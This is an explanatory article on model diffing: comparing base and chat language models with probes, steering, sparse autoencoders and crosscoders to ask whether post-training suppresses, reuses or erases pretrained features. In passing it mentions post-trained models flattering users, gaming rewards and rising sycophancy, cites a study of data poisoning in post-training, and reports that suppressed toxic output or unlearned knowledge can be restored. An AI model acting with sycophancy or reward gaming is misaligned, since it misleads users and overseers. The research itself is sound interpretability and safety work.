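# Model diffing between base and chat language models: are pretrained features suppressed or rewritten?

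## Base models, chat models and the internals that can be compared

Model diffing compares the internals of two related neural networks to find what changed between them. The usual pair is a base language model and the chat model a developer makes from it. A base model is a network after pretraining, during which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. A chat model is the same network after post-training (any training that follows pretraining), which teaches it to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. It has the same layers and the same number of weights as the base model.

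Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, give two reasons for comparing the two. Post-training takes far less computation than pretraining and makes more targeted changes, so the changes should be easier to understand than the whole network. Post-training is also where many worrying behaviors emerge, such as flattering the user or gaming a reward, and studying the differences might catch them before release. They add that base models probably show these behaviors too, and that post-training likely changes how often they appear and what triggers them.

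### From base model to chat model

Most developers publish little about how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models with their data and intermediate checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by a "midtraining" run on 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code and question answering. For the 32-billion-weight version, pretraining and midtraining together took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. The midtraining data deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning, so the base model has already been trained on assistant-like text before post-training begins. For that reason alone, some of what looks new in a chat model may come from pretraining or midtraining.

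Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects questions $q$ with good answers $y$ and trains the network to imitate the answers. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, write the quantity to minimise as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the network with weights $\theta$ gives to each token of the answer, given the question and the tokens before it. This is the pretraining objective again, on different text, and usually only the tokens of the answer count towards it. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think model went through about 2.27 million such examples.

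Preference learning comes next. Its data are pairs of answers to one question, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. The common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid q)}\right).$$

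Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the network from before this stage, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the new network departs from the frozen one. The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios. Training can widen this gap by making the good answer more likely or the bad one less likely, and the loss is the same either way. The loss also has no term for the internal machinery that produced the bad answer, so it doesn't depend on how that answer's probability falls.

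DPO can change a network in ways that imitating the same texts cannot. Ettinger and colleagues paired preferred answers from a strong model with rejected answers from a much weaker one. Continued supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers lowered a development model's average score over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it from 70.3 to 72.9.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the network writes answers and training adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from a reward model trained on human preferences or from a mechanical check, such as running a program against test cases. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the network writes a group of answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. Some of these stages penalise distance from a reference model. *Sequential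 Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) identifies this reference as the model produced by the preceding stage, so it is usually not the base model.

A chat model is therefore the result of several training stages, and its difference from the base model combines their effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose rate of sycophantic agreement (siding with the user whether or not the user is right) more than doubles at the DPO stage and stays elevated through reinforcement learning. Comparing only the base and final models would show this change but not the stage at which it arose.

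### What a comparison can look at

Post-training starts from a copy of the base model, so every weight in the chat model has a counterpart in the base model. Researchers can subtract one set of weights from the other and study the difference. They can also run both models on the same text and compare their internal states, which are the vectors each layer computes at each token, or their output distributions, which are the probabilities each model assigns to every possible next token.

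Comparing weights covers all inputs, but the small numerical differences are hard to interpret. Internal states are easier to connect with meanings, but a difference shows up only if the chosen texts bring it out. Comparing output distributions shows that something changed on a given text, but not where in the model it changed.

Because the parts correspond, the two models can be mixed. Dumas and colleagues took Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and progressively replaced layers of the base version with the matching layers of the chat version. With half the layers replaced, the hybrid had begun to follow instructions but kept the directness of the base model. When asked "Who trained you?", the early hybrids answered ChatGPT by OpenAI, and the answer changed to Gemma and Google only after the replacement passed layers 20 to 25. The researchers guess that in the early hybrids the chat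 layers supplied the information that the speaker was a chatbot, and the remaining base layers turned "chatbot" into the one best known from their training text. If this guess from one informal experiment is right, the base layers were still applying what they had learned in pretraining to new input.

### The residual stream, attention and MLP blocks

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps one running vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds something to it:

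$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream inside that layer after attention has added its output. The formula omits a rescaling step. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into probabilities for the next token. Because layers only add to the stream, its final state is a sum of contributions, and a researcher can ask what each component contributed. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its opposite.

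Attention moves information between positions. At each token it computes weights over the tokens so far and copies in a mixture of their contents, so that the state at "it" can come to include material from the noun that "it" stands for. The MLP block (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, use a decomposition of this block that recurs throughout the research on post-training:

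$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i} \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Each hidden unit, or neuron, $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, and $\sigma$ is now a simple nonlinear function. The product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when the stream $x$ points in the same direction as the key. The block adds $v_i$ to the stream, scaled by $\sigma(x \cdot k_i)$. GPT-2 medium, an older OpenAI model with 24 layers and a stream of 1,024 numbers, has 4,096 such key-value pairs in each layer.

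A value vector is a fixed set of weights, so you can find which tokens it promotes without running any text, by multiplying it with the network's vector for each token in the vocabulary. Lee and colleagues did this for GPT-2 medium. One value vector in layer 12 had its highest products with words like "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Another, in layer 19, had its highest products with swear words, "garbage" and "trash". Whether either vector affects a particular sentence depends on its key, and therefore on what the earlier layers have added to the stream.

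### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input or upcoming output that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the user having asked for something dangerous. Much of the research treats a feature as a direction in the residual stream. The further the state extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present, and pushing the state further that way strengthens the feature's effect on the output. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a feature's activation both predict the concept and play a causal part in how the network expresses it. They regard directions as a useful approximation and cite counterexamples, including concepts that lie along curved surfaces.

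Linear probes, steering, activation patching and KL divergence recur in almost every study that compares a base model with its chat model.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal states. Lee and colleagues, for instance, trained one on the last-layer states of GPT-2 medium for about 560,000 labelled comments, and it distinguished toxic from non-toxic comments with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. This shows that the states contain information about toxicity, but the model may not use it, so a probe alone cannot establish what drives a behaviour.

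Steering means adding a vector to the network's internal states, or subtracting one, while it generates text. When Lee and colleagues subtracted the probe's direction from the last layer, the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.245, with only a slight loss of fluency. This is causal evidence that the direction can affect toxicity, which the probe could not provide. It is weaker evidence about how the network normally works, because steering can affect the output through pathways that the network never uses on ordinary text.

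Activation patching replaces internal states in one run with those from another and measures how the output changes. To find where a network retrieves the Eiffel Tower's location, a researcher might take one layer's state from a sentence about the tower, insert it into a sentence about the Colosseum, and see whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. The two runs can also come from different models, in which case patching locates the difference between them. A patch that leaves the output unchanged is hard to interpret, because networks often carry the same information along several paths.

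KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is a number for how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{w} P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)},$$

summed over all possible next tokens $w$. It is zero when the two agree exactly. Dumas and colleagues used it to score a patch between models: they ran middle-layer states of the Gemma base model through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured how far the output fell from the chat model's own. If adding some candidate component to the base states shrinks that distance, the component holds part of what makes the two models behave differently.

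### Sparse autoencoders

Probes only find features that a researcher already knows to look for. Examining individual neurons mostly fails as a way to list a network's features without naming them in advance, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, known as superposition, is that a network represents many more features than it has neurons or dimensions. A space of 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly so, and the overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. Barez and colleagues describe superposition as still a hypothesis and point out that neurons with mixed meanings can arise without it.

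A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for unmixing such states. It is a small separate network with two parts. The encoder turns an internal state $h$ into a long list of numbers $z$, usually several times longer than $h$ itself, and the decoder rebuilds $h$ as a sum of learned directions weighted by those numbers. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

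where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt state. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second is a penalty on the total size of the numbers in $z$, and it drives most of them to zero. The penalty is essential. With more directions than dimensions there are endless ways to write the same vector as a sum, and the demand for few active terms is what picks one out.

Each entry in the learned dictionary is called a latent. Researchers label a latent by looking for what the passages that activate it most have in common. Ideally, they then test the label by steering along the latent's direction to see whether the output changes accordingly. A latent can be a poor estimate of a feature. The size penalty shrinks activations even when a feature is present, so many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations. Two dictionaries trained from different random starting points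 can learn different latents, and the network may contain features that have no latent of their own.

The simplest way to use an SAE for model diffing is to train it on the base model, apply it to both models, and look for latents that are more active in the chat model. Dumas and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 2B and found nothing interpretable. They suspected, among other things, that the special tokens marking conversation turns interfere, or that the two models differ too much for a dictionary trained only on the base model. Crosscoders address the same problem by learning one dictionary for both models at once.

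### What became of the old machinery

When a chat model no longer does something its base model did, all these tools can help investigate what happened to the internal mechanisms behind that behavior.

GPT-2 medium has a value vector that promotes swear words. If the model stops swearing after post-training, training may have overwritten that vector. It may instead have changed the input to the vector's key so that the key no longer fires, or the key may fire as before while a later component adds the opposite. The output is clean in all three cases, so reading it does not reveal which change occurred. Lee and colleagues applied DPO to GPT-2 medium and concluded that the capabilities from pretraining were "not removed, but rather bypassed". They could restore the toxic output with a simple intervention. They studied one small model and one behaviour, so the result may not hold for other networks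 or other kinds of training.

Whether post-training suppresses or rewrites pretrained features affects how we should interpret a chat model that slips into base-like text. Dumas and colleagues mention that reinforcement learning from human feedback is commonly pictured as putting a friendly mask on a "shoggoth", a shapeless monster from horror fiction that stands for the raw base model. This picture makes it natural to describe a slip as the base model fighting its way out, and the chat model as being in conflict with itself. Such a conflict requires, at the least, that the old tendency is still active while something else holds it back. If post-training has overwritten the tendency, there is nothing left to hold back. If the old machinery is intact but idle, a slip may mean only that an unusual input has switched it on again.

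## Six things fine-tuning can do to a pretrained feature

When something in the input activates a pretrained feature, the feature adds a vector to the residual stream. Later layers read that vector, which shifts the output. Fine-tuning can change one of these steps without changing the others, and the effect on the feature depends on which step it changes.

### The six outcomes

A base model might have a feature that responds to hostile messages and makes a hostile reply more likely. The chat model has *kept* the feature if hostile messages activate it as before and it still makes hostile replies more likely.

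The feature is *bypassed* if it is intact but ordinary inputs no longer activate it. Its direction is unchanged, and it would still push towards a hostile reply if it fired, but the output of earlier layers no longer reaches its threshold. An unusual input may still activate it. Lee and colleagues' swear-word vector in GPT-2 medium is a real example.

The feature is *opposed* if hostile messages still activate it but another component cancels its effect. Unlike a bypassed feature, which contributes nothing on the same message, an opposed feature still pushes towards a hostile reply, and the residual stream adds this push to the one against it.

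The feature is *reused* if it activates as before but later layers turn it into a different output, perhaps a calming reply. The push towards hostility no longer exists, so no component has to cancel it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions and concluded that post-training mainly changed how the answer depends on a property that probes could already find in the internal states.

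The feature is *rewritten* if its direction, triggers or effects have changed so much that the original feature is gone. For example, the neurons that detected hostility might now respond to requests for medical advice. Unlike a reused feature, a rewritten one no longer tracks hostility, though the network may still detect hostility in some other way. The feature is *erased* if the network can no longer detect hostility at all and nothing in its weights would help it relearn the distinction faster.

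"Suppressed" can mean either bypassed or opposed, and some researchers use it even more broadly for any drop in the old output. *Suppression or Deletion*, a 2026 study of image classifiers, goes beyond measuring output. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features of a class and tests whether steering can restore them.

### A worked example

Let the margin be the score for the old behaviour minus the score for the best alternative, so that the model shows the old behaviour when the margin is positive. In the base model,

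$$\text{margin} = 3a - 2, \qquad a = \max(0, s).$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the input along the feature, and $a$ is the feature's activation. Later layers give the activation a weight of 3, and the alternative starts 2 points ahead. An ordinary hostile message has $s = 2$, which gives a margin of 4. Three chat models each lower that margin to −2 in a different way.

| Model | Change | $a$ at $s=2$ | Margin at $s=2$ | Margin at $s=4$ |
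|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Bypassed | shifts $s$ by −2.5 | 0 | −2 | 2.5 |
| Opposed | adds −6 to the margin | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Reused | changes the weight 3 to 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

The last row shows the simplest form of reuse. In a fuller case, the activation would also have a new effect, such as adding $3a$ to the score for a calming reply.

The three chat models give the same answer to an ordinary message, but the value of $a$ on that message separates the bypassed model, where it is 0, from the opposed model, where it is 2. Leakage (base-like behaviour in a model trained out of it) doesn't distinguish these two, because a message twice as strong brings the old behaviour back in both. The message strength at which the old behaviour returns doesn't reliably distinguish them either. If the bypassed model's shift were −2 instead of −2.5, its margin would be $3(s-2)-2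 = 3s-8$ for every $s$ of 2 or more, which is exactly the opposed model's margin. The two margins would differ only on weaker inputs, where both are negative and neither model shows the old behaviour.

The activation $a$ is 2 for both the opposed and the reused feature, so it does not distinguish them. To tell them apart, you need to know how the activation affects the output. One estimate of this effect multiplies the activation by the rate at which the output changes with it. In the example, this gives $2 \times 3 = 6$ for the opposed feature and $2 \times 0 = 0$ for the reused one.

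Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, applied a measure of this kind to real language models. They used several unlearning methods (training meant to remove chosen knowledge) to make Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model from Meta, stop answering questions about celebrities. They then scored each neuron's influence on the probability of the old answer before and after unlearning. Real removal should reduce positive influence, but they found that negative influence grew by more than positive influence shrank, which is the pattern of an opposed feature.

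They also tested this reading by adding a penalty on the growth of negative influence to one of the methods. After training without the penalty, retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts raised accuracy on the rest from 0 to 48%. After training with the penalty, accuracy rose to only 15%. So the growth in negative influence does seem to have left knowledge in the model, at least in this kind of training, which aims to remove specific facts and is much narrower than ordinary post-training.

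### A published case close to the example

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built a small network in which they could follow every contribution. It compresses 16 input features into four numbers, then reconstructs the features from those numbers. They trained it to stop reconstructing one feature, B, while keeping the compression step fixed. In 100 such models, training lowered a constant (the bias) in B's output unit until the unit stayed at zero, much as the shift in $s$ does in the worked example.

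Samanta and colleagues found that restoring that one constant brought back part of the detection. AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random input with B above a random input without it (0.5 is guessing), rose from 0.505 to 0.815. With the threshold set for about 1% false alarms, the repaired unit caught 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

They also tried replacing the silenced output with the absolute value of the hidden score. This made the unit's output much larger, but its AUROC was 0.159, far worse than guessing, because it responded more to inputs without B. When an intervention appears to bring back an old behaviour, it is worth checking that the behaviour returns on the right inputs and only on those.

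### Where suppression ends and erasure begins

Researchers disagree about when a feature counts as erased. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts it as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can recover it without changing the weights. By this standard, the common unlearning methods RMU and NPO erase knowledge, even though light fine-tuning can bring some of it back. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) use a stricter test in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They briefly retrain the model on no more data than it was made to forget, and call the forgetting reversible if performance nearly recovers.

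The two tests can give opposite results on the same model. Xu and colleagues found that when unlearning had badly damaged a model's overall performance, brief retraining could restore it but prompting and worked examples could not. Prompting is the more useful test for predicting whether a deployed chat model will leak, since users don't retrain the model. It is less useful for determining what happened to the feature, because weights that relearn a skill after a little training must still hold something of it.

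Suppression can also turn into erasure if training goes on long enough. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which every symbol can expand in six interchangeable ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three of the six. The models soon stopped producing the three deleted expansions, but for a long time afterwards they still processed them correctly in the context. Swapping a permitted expansion for a deleted one hardly changed the internal state or the next prediction. The internal states for permitted and deleted expansions drifted apart, and the predictions got worse, only after orders of magnitude more steps.

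Luo and colleagues traced the two stages to different causes by varying the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each training step. After $t$ steps, a steady push in one direction moves a weight by about $\eta t$, while random noise moves it by about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ for a steady push and $1/\eta^2$ for noise. The time taken to lose the old output scaled as $1/\eta$, and the time taken to lose the internal representation scaled as $1/\eta^2$. On this account, the objective drives the change in behaviour, and the old representation decays later through accumulated noise.

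Under the six definitions, the early stage looks most like reuse, because the representation is intact and the model produces different outputs from it. The late stage moves towards erasure. The same order appeared in a small transformer pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped producing French well before step 100, and its representation of French broke down only after that. In the existing code models Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B and 1.5B, the two stages separated only in limited cases, so it is unclear how far ordinary post-training gets towards the late stage.

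### What each outcome predicts

Each outcome predicts a different pattern across five measurements. "New component" in the table means whatever fine-tuning added to hold the old behaviour back.

| Outcome | Feature dictionary | Probe for the old property | Activation on ordinary inputs | Output once the new component is removed | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Same latent in both models | Succeeds | As in the base model | No component to remove | Nothing to relearn |
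| Bypassed | Latent exists but rarely fires in the chat model | Usually succeeds | Near zero | Old behaviour returns | Fast |
| Opposed | Same latent in both, plus a new one for the opposing component | Succeeds | As in the base model | Old behaviour returns | Fast |
| Reused | Same latent in both | Succeeds | As in the base model | No return unless the old output weights come back | Fast |
| Rewritten | Old latent missing or changed in the chat model | May succeed by another route | No longer tracks the old property | No return | Slower; depends on what remains |
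| Erased | Latent only in the base model | Fails, however flexible | None | No return | About as slow as first learning |

No single column of the table separates all six outcomes, and the dictionary column is the coarsest of the five. *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, a 2024 study of small models, matched the latents of a model trained on Python code with those of its fine-tuned descendants and classified them as persisting, emerging or disappearing. Only 959 of the original features persisted into either descendant. The rest could have been bypassed, rewritten or erased, or the descendant's dictionary might have failed to learn a latent for them.

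A failed probe is also weak evidence that a feature is gone. When Samanta and colleagues also trained the compressing part of their network, a linear probe's score for B fell from 0.867 to 0.511, close to chance, but a more flexible probe built from decision trees still reached 0.722. Adding a little noise to the states lowered the second score to 0.502, so the information had survived only in a faint and fragile form. Relearning speed can reveal remnants that probes miss. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, a 2023 study, used it to show that a storytelling ability remained after it had disappeared from the output.

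### Features that are hard to sort

Some features keep their direction but start to fire in new contexts. Suppose a base model has an apology feature that fires on letters of regret, and in the chat model it also fires at the start of refusals. The feature still fires on the letters, so that behavior is kept, and the refusals are a new trigger that should be recorded separately. The feature would count as rewritten only if it had stopped firing on the letters.

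Crosscoders handle a feature badly when fine-tuning changes where it activates. Each latent has a single activation for both models and a separate output direction for each, so one latent cannot represent an apology feature that is active only in the chat model at some words and in both models at others. The crosscoder may instead split the feature across several latents. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found pairs of latents, one apparently unique to the chat model and one to the base model, that pointed in exactly the same direction. Taken at face value, such a pair would mean that post-training had erased one feature and created another.

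A feature can also be spread over many neurons, and fine-tuning can affect some of them differently from others. In the worked example, suppose three neurons, each with weight 1 and activation 2, replace the single activation. The margin is still $6 - 2 = 4$. Fine-tuning could silence one neuron and add a component that contributes −4 against the other two, which gives $4 - 4 - 2 = -2$. A third of this feature is bypassed and two thirds are opposed, so it makes sense to report the proportions. The new component is also harder to find, because it may be as spread out as the feature. Lee and colleagues found that DPO had changed every weight matrix in GPT-2 medium very slightly, with no single part responsible.

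In Samanta and colleagues' 100 models, B and another feature, A, point in opposite directions along one line, so deleting B's direction deletes A's too. Sharing space can also shrink a feature that no training signal targets. When the researchers trained 30 of these models with loss only on the 15 outputs other than B's, the length of B's vector inside the network fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they set B to zero in the inputs and repeated the training, the length didn't change.

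Their explanation is that B interferes with the reconstruction of its neighbours. If B varies independently of the other features, then under simplifying assumptions the loss on the others is

$$L(v) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\, v^{\mathsf T} H v,$$

where $v$ is the vector B adds to the hidden state, $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of B, $n$ is the number of outputs and $H$ measures how strongly the other outputs pick up each direction. The extra term is smallest when $v$ shrinks in every direction the others can see. If large models behave the same way, a pretrained feature could fade during post-training simply because it gets in the way of features the new data use more. Samanta and colleagues have only shown this in a toy network, and say so.

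### Explaining a change takes more than two explanations

Most of these measurements need the base model for comparison. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should explain the change itself instead of only comparing separate explanations of the two models. Their ten requirements include a common set of measurements for both models, the location of the change inside the network, a causal test, and a placebo control that separates the effect of the training in question from the drift that any fine-tuning causes.

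One example is a small Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The model recommended urgent care 29% of the time before fine-tuning, and this rate fell by more than 10 points, the preset threshold for a real shift. A placebo model, fine-tuned the same way on correct advice, showed no significant change. Replacing the fine-tuned model's states at the third-to-last layer with the original model's raised its rate by 11.8 points, and the reverse swap lowered the original model's rate by 18.3 points.

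They then trained one sparse autoencoder on both models' states at that layer. Of the 20 features whose activation had changed most, eight had become less active. None of the eight was among the fine-tuned model's 20 most active features, so someone studying only that model would have had no reason to look for them.

Careful researchers may already compare models on the same inputs and test causes by patching. The placebo control is the most useful addition for sorting features, because a drop in activation that also follows harmless training is weak evidence about the behaviour under study. Even all these checks together don't sort the eight weakened features. Lower activation is equally consistent with a feature being bypassed, rewritten or erased, and the swap shows that the layer matters but not which of these happened to any one feature in it.

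## Shared and model-specific features: what a crosscoder measures

A crosscoder learns from the states of two models at once and gives each latent two directions, one per model. It can therefore show that a feature points one way in the base model and another way in the chat model. A sparse autoencoder trained on both models' states can't show this, because it has only one direction for each latent. If a feature helps to describe only the chat model's states, the crosscoder's direction for the base model should shrink towards zero, so a researcher can find such features by comparing the lengths of the two directions.

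Like a sparse autoencoder, a crosscoder doesn't require researchers to guess in advance what to look for. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that the usual safety benchmarks, by contrast, can only test for risks that someone has already thought of, because people write them.

### One activation, two directions

To train a crosscoder, a researcher picks a layer, often the middle one, and runs the base model and the chat model on the same text. Each token then has a pair of residual stream vectors, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$. The encoder reads both and computes a single activation for each latent $j$:

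$$f_j = \max\left(0,\; e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\right).$$

Training sets the encoder vectors $e_j$ and the constant $b_j$. Most activations are zero at any one token, as in a sparse autoencoder. The decoder then rebuilds each model's state from the same activations, using that model's own directions:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + c^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + c^{\text{chat}}.$$

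The vectors $c$ don't depend on the text. Suppose a latent's chat direction has length 1 and its base direction has length 0.05. When the latent fires at strength 10, it adds a vector of length 10 to the rebuilt chat state and one of length 0.5 to the rebuilt base state.

The encoder adds up the evidence from both models' states before setting negative totals to zero. A latent can therefore fire when only one model's state contains the feature, and $f_j$ alone does not show which model supplied the evidence.

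Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method as a way to follow features through the layers of a single model. A feature's direction often changes from layer to layer, so matching by direction would count one feature as several. A crosscoder instead identifies a feature by the data it fires on. When it compares two models, one latent can therefore have a quite different direction in each model and still count as one feature.

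### Why the penalty pushes latents towards one model

The loss adds the two rebuilding errors to a sparsity penalty:

$$L = \lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right).$$

The penalty multiplies each activation by the lengths of the latent's directions. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

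The formula adds the two lengths separately. An alternative is to concatenate the two directions and take the length of the combined vector, which would make the crosscoder an ordinary sparse autoencoder on double-length states. The choice matters most when one direction is short, as in the earlier latent with lengths 1 and 0.05. Its combined length is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 1.001$, so the base direction adds only about 0.1% to the penalty, which creates very little pressure to remove it. The separate sum is 1.05, so removing the base direction cuts the penalty by almost 5%, and training will shrink that direction to zero unless it noticeably improves the rebuilt base state.

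The two penalties also treat shared features differently. For a latent with two directions of length 1, the separate sum is 2 and the combined length is about 1.41. Splitting it into one latent for each model gives a total of 2 under both penalties. The combined length therefore favours the shared latent, while the separate sum is the same for both arrangements, which is one source of spurious chat-only latents for features that the base model also has.

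Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the combined length gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active latents. They chose the sum of the separate lengths because they wanted latents specific to one layer or model, and because it makes the loss comparable with that of ordinary sparse autoencoders. But the loss does not require any latent to be exclusive. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) notes that researchers judge exclusivity only after training, from the lengths of the directions.

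### The relative decoder norm

That judgement rests on one number per latent. Minder and colleagues define it as

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)}\right).$$

A latent with equal lengths scores 0.5. One that writes only to the chat model scores 1, and one that writes only to the base model scores 0. For lengths of 1.0 (chat) and 0.05 (base), the score is

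$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1.0 - 0.05}{1.0}\right) = 0.975.$$

Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if its score is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. The names "chat-only" and "base-only" are loose, since a latent that scores 0.9 still has a base direction a fifth as long as its chat direction. A latent that falls between these bands, for example at 0.75, belongs to no group.

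The formula varies between papers. *Delta-Crosscoder* divides the base length by the sum of the two lengths, so a score near 1 marks a base-only latent. With the chat length in the numerator instead, the ratio is 0.952 for the example. Both papers credit their formula to Lindsey and colleagues. At a cut-off of 0.95, a latent counts as chat-only under the formula of Minder and colleagues if its base direction is up to 10% as long as its chat direction, while the limit under the plain ratio is about 5%. Counts of exclusive latents from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

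Neither version accounts for direction. To compare directions, researchers compute the cosine similarity between a latent's two decoder vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

Lindsey and colleagues published the first diff of this kind in October 2024. They trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, and of its base model. They described the work as preliminary, like results shown at a lab meeting.

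The relative decoder norms fell into three clear clusters: base-only, shared and chat-only. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, so about 99% of the dictionary was not exclusive to either. Almost all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models. Lindsey and colleagues took this as a sign that these latents represent the same concepts and have the same function in both.

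A few thousand shared latents had low or negative alignment. Lindsey and colleagues didn't study these in depth, but suspected that the chat model uses an old concept in a new way. There are roughly as many of these latents as there are latents exclusive to one model, so looking only at exclusive latents may miss a large part of the change.

Some of the base-only latents responded to human-assistant conversations unlike the ones Anthropic trains Claude to have. One fired on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. These latents may represent pretrained habits that post-training removed. But Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "cherrypicked" and report that they could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents. They had more success when they started from particular tokens and looked at which latents fired there.

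Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B and released the crosscoder. It had 16,384 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, half general text and half chatbot conversations. On average, 81 latents fired at each token and accounted for about 78% of the variation in each model's states. The same three clusters appeared. Most shared latents had closely aligned directions, but a few had low or negative alignment, as in Claude.

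Kissane and colleagues found the base-only latents hard to understand at a glance. One of them seemed to fire where an assistant starts to answer an instruction, while a chat-only latent seemed to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the answer. They wondered whether fine-tuning has to "delete" and replace outdated representations of how users and assistants interact.

Both latents mark the switch from user to assistant, so they may be a single feature that came to fire a few tokens earlier. This is a guess, because Kissane and colleagues measured alignment only within shared latents. A commenter on the replication post suggested that, instead of deleting the feature, fine-tuning may have switched it on permanently in the chat model. The crosscoder would then absorb it into the constant $c^{\text{chat}}$, and the latent would look base-only even though the feature is active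 at every token in the chat model.

### Why exclusive latents fire so often

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (early 2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues investigated why exclusive latents are so hard to interpret. They compared a smaller model resembling Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. Latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired on unrelated contexts. Minder and colleagues also found that exclusive latents in Gemma 2 2B often fire more frequently than shared ones.

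To find the cause, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated artificial states for two imaginary models from a known set of features, some shared and some exclusive. In one run, 4,096 latents were available to learn 450 true features, and exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. In another, only 1,024 latents were available to learn 700 true features, and the exclusive latents fired more often.

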